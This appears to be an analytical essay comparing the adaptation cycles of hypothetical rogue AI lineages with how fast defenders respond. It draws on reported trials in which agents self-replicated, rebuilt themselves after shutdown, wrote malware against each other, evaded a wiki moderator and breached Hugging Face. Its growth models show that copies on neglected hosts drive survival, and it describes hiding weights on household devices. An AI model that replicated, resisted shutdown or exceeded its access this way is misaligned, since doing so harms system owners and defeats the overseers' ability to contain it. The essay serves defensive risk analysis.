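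In one Fudan trial, the researchers told the same Qwen model to keep its program from being stopped. When they stopped it by hand, a new version started immediately. The agent had prepared for this in advance, so the trial shows how quickly an agent can recover after preparation, not how fast it can respond to a surprise. It was also a single trial, and the agent was following instructions.

Only 44% of the AI worm's attempts to take over a machine succeeded. It usually failed because the model chose the right attack but got the details wrong. Other copies then tried again, and over a week the worm took control of about 70% of the network. Repeated attempts probably contributed as much as clever adaptation, but they would work less well against a defender who noticed the first failure.

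The worm could also exploit flaws disclosed after its model was trained. The researchers included three machines with such flaws, disclosed in April and May 2026, and gave the worm access to published information about them. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. The model did not need retraining, so a lineage need not take long to learn about a new flaw once the information is public. The test does not show how soon a worm would find that information without the researchers' help.

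In a test published in August 2026, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model conflicting jobs, each rewriting a shared program in a different programming language, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. None of the agents knew about the others. Once they noticed the conflict, they wrote self-replicating malware to use against each other within four hours, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*.

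The agents changed their behaviour a lot in a short time, but they copied malware, not themselves. Newer models such as Mythos settled the conflict by negotiation in 98% of cases, so the result is better evidence of how quickly an agent can change its approach than of how often current models would behave this way.

### What later copies inherit

In Anthropic's October research, small models left notes for later copies of themselves. According to Nolan, their success rate at setting up a working model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The later copies were no more intelligent, but they could avoid mistakes that earlier copies had recorded.

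The 84% is the best result from any later generation, so part of the rise may be luck. The gain may also depend on the copies facing similar machines, since notes about one kind of TV box would probably be less useful on a different device. Wrong notes could spread as easily as good ones.

Each new copy of the worm also received a list of the remaining machines. All copies shared any passwords they found, so a password from one machine could open another that an earlier copy had failed to enter. Sharing this information is almost instantaneous because the copies only have to exchange a short piece of text.

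The worm also sometimes rewrote its own program after a failed attempt, although nobody had told it to improve its code. Since the worm transferred that program when it copied itself, later copies could in principle inherit a useful change. Because of this, the researchers put all their safety controls outside the machines the worm could reach. They also stopped relying on the worm's own logs and checked each machine independently.

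All of these changes were to notes, passwords or program code. None required retraining the model, so a lineage could improve this way over hours or days. However, such changes can only help a model make better use of abilities it already has. The worm's model kept making coding errors throughout the experiment.

### The wiki incident

Outside the laboratory, the most precisely dated example of agents responding to a defender comes from DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers. Thousands of AI agents, apparently OpenAI's, used it as a message board in May and June 2026. They exchanged answers to a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Outside researchers found the activity in late August and reconstructed about 18,000 posts, according to TechSpot. The dates below come from a timeline by Willison.

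| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents begin posting lists of links |
| 2 June | A human moderator notices the posts and removes them |
| 16 June | Mass editing begins, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | Agents notice that a moderator is deleting pages, and start making backup copies |
| 22 June | Activity falls to zero |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic |

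The moderator took nine days to notice the first posts. The agents' response time is harder to establish because the timeline does not show when the later round of deletions began. If it began after the mass editing started, the agents responded within three days. They may have responded within hours, since one agent posted a warning on 19 June that included the time to the minute and directed others to a backup page.

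That warning let agents benefit from something another agent had noticed, much as the notes in Anthropic's experiment did. But any agent that read the page could use the warning, whether or not it was a copy of the agent that wrote it, so a change of tactics could spread without agents copying themselves.

Fortune (2026) reports that activity stopped abruptly after people or programs linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. The researchers infer that OpenAI's staff had learned of the agents and shut them down. The timing supports this, although a training run that happened to end that day would look the same from outside. OpenAI disputed that the activity was hacking and said it had not reviewed the report before publication, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*.

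If the researchers are right, the incident illustrates how much depends on who responds. When the moderator deleted pages, the agents made more. OpenAI could stop the agents because they were working in its own training runs. They were not an independent lineage, and their persistence is weak evidence about whether they could have survived without OpenAI's computers.

Some agents may still have been running after edits to DseWiki stopped on 22 June. Edits resumed nine days later, possibly from a different run. Axios reports that volunteers also found other sites where agents had gathered, so anyone watching only DseWiki would have missed any agents that had moved elsewhere.

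### Detecting the Hugging Face breach

The July breach of Hugging Face also involved agents under OpenAI's control, but this time there were two defenders, whose response times have to be measured separately. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on Thursday 16 July and had detected it that week. If the week is counted from Monday, Hugging Face detected the intrusion two to five days after the agents' first commands on Saturday 11 July.

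Hugging Face does not give the hour it detected or contained the breach in its statement. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calls the incident a four-day breach. Counted from 11 July, it would have ended around 15 July, which fits Hugging Face's account.

Hugging Face could see only the intrusion into its own systems, but it noticed the agents at least three days before OpenAI's alert on 19 July.

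The agents ran their first commands at Hugging Face three days after reaching the internet, but many agents shared the work. METR (2026) and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. A rogue AI with only a few copies of itself could not divide the work in this way, and might take much longer or fail.

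OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unedited transcripts, so their account is better supported than a company's statement alone would be. However, according to Fortune, OpenAI set the terms of the review and limited it to roughly the week of the breach. The evidence for the earlier alerts and fixes, including the agents' one-day change of method after the tests resumed, therefore still comes mainly from OpenAI.

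## Comparing response times with adaptation cycles

Defenders take from about a minute to several years to respond. Nobody has measured the adaptation cycle of a rogue AI lineage outside a laboratory, so any comparison has to assume one. The table assumes cycles of an hour, a day and a week, and divides each response time by each cycle length. The result is the number of cycles the lineage could complete before the defender acts, so a result below 1 means the defender acts before the first cycle ends.

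The one-hour figure has some experimental support. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the safety group Palisade Research reports that an agent needed 30 to 60 minutes to break into a server and start a working copy of itself there. A chain of three such copies, on machines in different countries, took 2 hours 41 minutes. An agent that also had to work out a new tactic might need longer. The one-day figure comes from OpenAI's agents, which changed how they passed messages in about a day. The one-week figure is a guess for changes that require a new supplier or succeed only after several failed attempts.

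| Response | Interval | Cycles of an hour (assumed) | Cycles of a day (assumed) | Cycles of a week (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS restricts a key leaked on GitHub | 67 seconds | 0.02 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 |
| Tether freezes stolen tokens after an alert | 23 minutes | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Phishing site goes offline after listing (median) | 5.5 hours | 5.5 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Dutch host messages a customer, if it does so at all (median) | 48 hours | 48 | 2 | 0.3 |
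| OpenAI takes a misused service offline after the first alert | 8 days | 192 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Registrar or registry disables a domain name (mean) | 9 days | 216 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Company patches a flaw on every machine (median) | 43 days | 1,032 | 43 | 6 |
| Owner patches a Cisco router flaw (median) | 232 days | 5,568 | 232 | 33 |
| Police prepare the Emotet takedown | 29 months | About 21,000 | About 880 | About 126 |

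The figures for the key, Tether, OpenAI and Emotet each come from a single case. Several of the other figures leave out cases that never ended, so the true ratios are probably higher.

Defenders are faster in the first two rows under all three assumed cycle lengths and slower in the last five, though only slightly slower in two of those if a cycle takes a week. In the phishing and hosting rows, the result depends on the assumed cycle length. A host that writes to its customer after 48 hours is far too slow for a lineage that adapts hourly, but fast enough for one that needs a week.

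### Why the ratio is not enough

A slow patch helps only a lineage that needs the unpatched flaw. The Cisco row is less alarming than it looks, because a router can't run a language model. A lineage could use one to relay traffic or reach other machines, but would still need somewhere else to run. Palisade ran its smaller models on a single data-centre processor and expects them to fit on a high-end consumer graphics card. Only a small fraction of the servers on the internet have suitable hardware.

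Defenders also work at the same time. Suppose a host, a key's issuer and a stablecoin's issuer are independently trying to stop the same copy. Each takes five days on average, and its chance of succeeding stays constant until it does. If the copy fails as soon as it loses any one of the three resources, it lasts 1.7 days on average, a third of the average for one defender. If it has spares and fails only when all three defenders have acted, it lasts 9.2 days on average.

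A lineage may go through many cycles without any useful change. If each cycle has a 1% chance of getting round an obstacle, a lineage that goes through 48 hourly cycles has a 38% chance of succeeding. At 10% per cycle, success is almost certain. Both figures assume that cycles are independent, so they are too high for a lineage whose copies share one model and tend to repeat its mistakes. Palisade repeatedly told OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to hack a server and install a working model on it. GPT-5.1 failed in all 85 attempts where it did not refuse, and more attempts would probably not have helped.

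Palisade compares its cycle of 30 to 60 minutes with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intruder, a figure from Mandiant's 2024 report, and concludes that copies would appear faster than people could find and remove them. If every copy made another each hour for 10 days, or 240 cycles, there would be more copies than atoms in the Earth, so something other than cycle length must limit the number of copies. Palisade thinks the main bottleneck is probably finding vulnerable servers with the right processors. Its researchers skipped that step by telling the agent which machine to attack.

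### When a lineage grows

A better comparison counts copies. If each running copy starts b new ones a day and lasts L days on average, it leaves b × L successors, and the lineage grows when

b × L > 1.

This is the condition from Qu and colleagues, with the takedown rate written as one divided by the mean lifetime.

Suppose each copy of a rogue AI lasts 3 days and starts a new copy every 5 days, on average. It leaves 0.6 successors, so ten copies leave six, those six leave about four, and the lineage dies out. Now suppose 10% of copies land somewhere neglected and last 60 days, while the rest still average 3. The mean lifetime is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 3 = 8.7 days. Each copy now leaves 1.74 successors on average, so the lineage grows even though 90% of copies last no longer than before.

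The next table shows what defenders would gain from different improvements.

| Improvement | Mean lifetime | Successors per copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 days | 1.74 |
| Close the fast 90% in half the time | 7.35 days | 1.47 |
| Close the fast 90% instantly | 6.0 days | 1.20 |
| Close the slow 10% after 20 days instead of 60 | 4.7 days | 0.94 |
| Cut the slow share from 10% to 3% | 4.7 days | 0.94 |

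If defenders closed nine in ten copies as soon as the copies started, their median response time would be zero, but the lineage would still grow because the tenth copy would have time to leave 12 successors. Closing the slow copies even after 20 days would be enough to reverse the growth. The slowest responses therefore matter more than the median, and money would do more good speeding up a slow host than a fast one.

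The 10% and the 60 days are invented but plausible. Of the servers that MaxiDed leased to abusive customers, the owners shut down at most 23% before the lease ended.

The copying rate is much less certain than the lifetimes. At a laboratory pace of one copy an hour, a lineage would grow unless its copies lasted less than an hour on average, and only the key and stablecoin responses are that fast. A lineage that rented its servers would grow more slowly because it would have to earn the rent. *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation* makes growth depend on whether an agent can keep earning the cost of its processor, for example $1 an hour. An agent that earned exactly that could stay online but could not pay for a copy. An agent that earned $2 an hour would have $24 a day left after rent, enough for 0.2 copies a day if each copy needed five days' rent ($120)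 to get started.

### What the calculation leaves out

The condition describes averages, so a small lineage can still die out through bad luck. If copies in the growing example started their successors at random times, a lineage that began with one copy would disappear about four times in five, because the first copy would probably be short-lived. A lineage that began with ten copies would disappear only about 15% of the time. Growth would also be slow, with the number of copies doubling roughly every 20 days, because most successors come from copies that produce them over two months.

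The calculation assumes that every copy keeps finding new servers at the same rate, but real targets and paying work would run out. *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation* expects numbers to level off for this reason or others, leaving something like an endemic virus that is hard to get rid of. The calculation also assumes that copies are removed independently, although revoking a shared key could stop many at once. A large lineage is also easier to notice than a small one.

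A more serious omission is that the example places new copies at random on fast and slow hosts, which understates how well the lineage could do. If a copy on a slow host placed its successors with the same host, each would last 60 days and produce 12 more, and the speed of the other hosts would hardly matter. The lineage would not need to plan this, because copies that happened to choose slow hosts would outlast the rest.

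### METR, RAND and the sceptics

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024), Clymer, Wijk and Barnes considered AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. They found no decisive barrier to such agents reaching a large scale, but disagreed about how likely this was.

No single obstacle is decisive, because an agent might overcome it, but a lineage has to overcome all of them. If there were five obstacles and it had a 60% chance at each, it would get past all five about 8% of the time. Palisade's tests showed a similar drop-off between stages. The largest openly available model tested took full control of its target in 64% of the attempts where it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only 19%.

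An agent that can replicate itself also has to attempt it. According to Palisade's paper, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a rise in self-replication ability from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but saw no model attempt it spontaneously. OpenAI no longer makes a model's release depend on this ability, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped it from the thresholds that trigger one of its stricter sets of safeguards. These decisions are better evidence of the companies' priorities than of how dangerous self-replication is.

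RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had already spread around the world, and finds serious problems with each. The first is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer roughly estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. Buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers would probably mistake the operation for an attack.

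The second option is to shut down the internet. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the root servers, the top level of the domain name system, have their headquarters in the US. But other servers keep copies of the root records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses instead. Physically cutting the connections would be harder, since there are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, as well as private links and satellites. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

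Vermeer sees more promise in a third measure, releasing other AI programs to hunt the rogue copies or use up the computing power they need. This is still speculative, and a program with enough freedom to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape control. But defenders would have a large advantage because they could run their programs on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would be limited to the machines it had broken into.

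Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, so these doubts have little bearing on a lineage of 20 copies. They are a good reason not to count on a last resort if the lineage grows to millions. Vermeer recommends coordinating with other countries before a crisis, because that would provide options that no government could arrange from scratch in time.

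Sceptics doubt that a lineage would get that far. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that the most capable models currently need too many resources to copy themselves, and that criminals using AI agents are a more realistic worry. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly argues that Palisade's results might look far less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Palisade concedes much of this, noting that its targets had no defensive layers and that each stored server login details where real applications rarely keep them.

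The objection about resources is strong for the leading models, which would also have to steal their own weights first, but weaker for small ones. Palisade's chain of three copies used a freely available model with 27 billion parameters, which runs on a single processor that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent.

O'Reilly's point about monitoring applies to a reasonably well-run company, whereas a rogue AI's growth depends on the least watched machines. But servers that can run these models may be watched more closely than most. Palisade's larger model needed two processors, which cost at least $3,600 a month to rent, and anyone paying that much has a reason to check what the machine is doing.

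### Where the crime analogy fails

Some differences between criminals and AI agents would make a lineage of agents harder to stop than the response intervals suggest. Police can't arrest it, and *Root Cause* doubts that the prospect of arrest would deter it. Criminals also give up when the work no longer seems worth the risk, as one booter operator did after the seizures, but an AI agent might carry on. Discussing why a model might seize computing power, the podcast presenter Wiblin points out that training rewards models for tackling problems with whatever means they can find.

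An agent can also wait more easily than a person. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that hides pieces of its weights on many household devices, along with a program that watches the news and restarts the agent when defenders relax. This would take long planning and access to many devices. If it worked, the hidden copy would be among the slowest for defenders to remove.

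Other differences favour defenders. A rogue AI lineage that loses every copy is gone unless somebody else restarts it, whereas a botnet operator who loses every server still has the skills and contacts to start again. The lineage also needs much more computing power than a spam operation, so it has fewer places to run undetected.

Defenders might also respond far more forcefully once they recognised a rogue AI. Gruetzemacher proposes escalating measures against an AI that resists human control, beginning with closer monitoring and the isolation of particular systems, up to a single data centre. If that fails, authorities could shut down cloud regions and parts of the network. As a last resort, they could cut off power and production, which would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Governments would not shut down a cloud region over ordinary crime such as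 spam, so response times measured against such crime could badly understate how fast defenders would act in an emergency.

Such a response would work best early. Gruetzemacher describes a short window after an AI escapes, when it is already capable but has no spare computers and still depends on ones that defenders can identify. The numerical example also supports responding early, since a lineage with one copy usually dies out, while one with ten usually survives.

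Defenders first have to recognise what they are facing. On the German wiki, a moderator was deleting the agents' posts almost three months before outside researchers found them. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants playing the US president's senior security advisers had to respond to a global cyberattack, and finding out who was behind it emerged as a key need. Only in the second turn, about a week later in game time, did RAND tell them that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

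The designers chose the one-week delay rather than measuring it. In that week, a lineage that doubled every 20 days would grow by about 27% in number of copies, while one that doubled every three days would grow to five times its starting number.

The decision could take even longer. Gruetzemacher would allow the most drastic measures only with very strong verification and approval at the highest political level, and accepts that verification may be slow. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers set clear procedures for escalating incidents and practise them regularly, which should at least save time inside the companies.

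A forceful response could also end too soon. Gruetzemacher treats containing an AI and neutralising it as separate steps, because cutting off power or network access to its computers does not necessarily delete it. If a government restored either one before anyone had found the surviving copies, the threat could return at nearly its former size.
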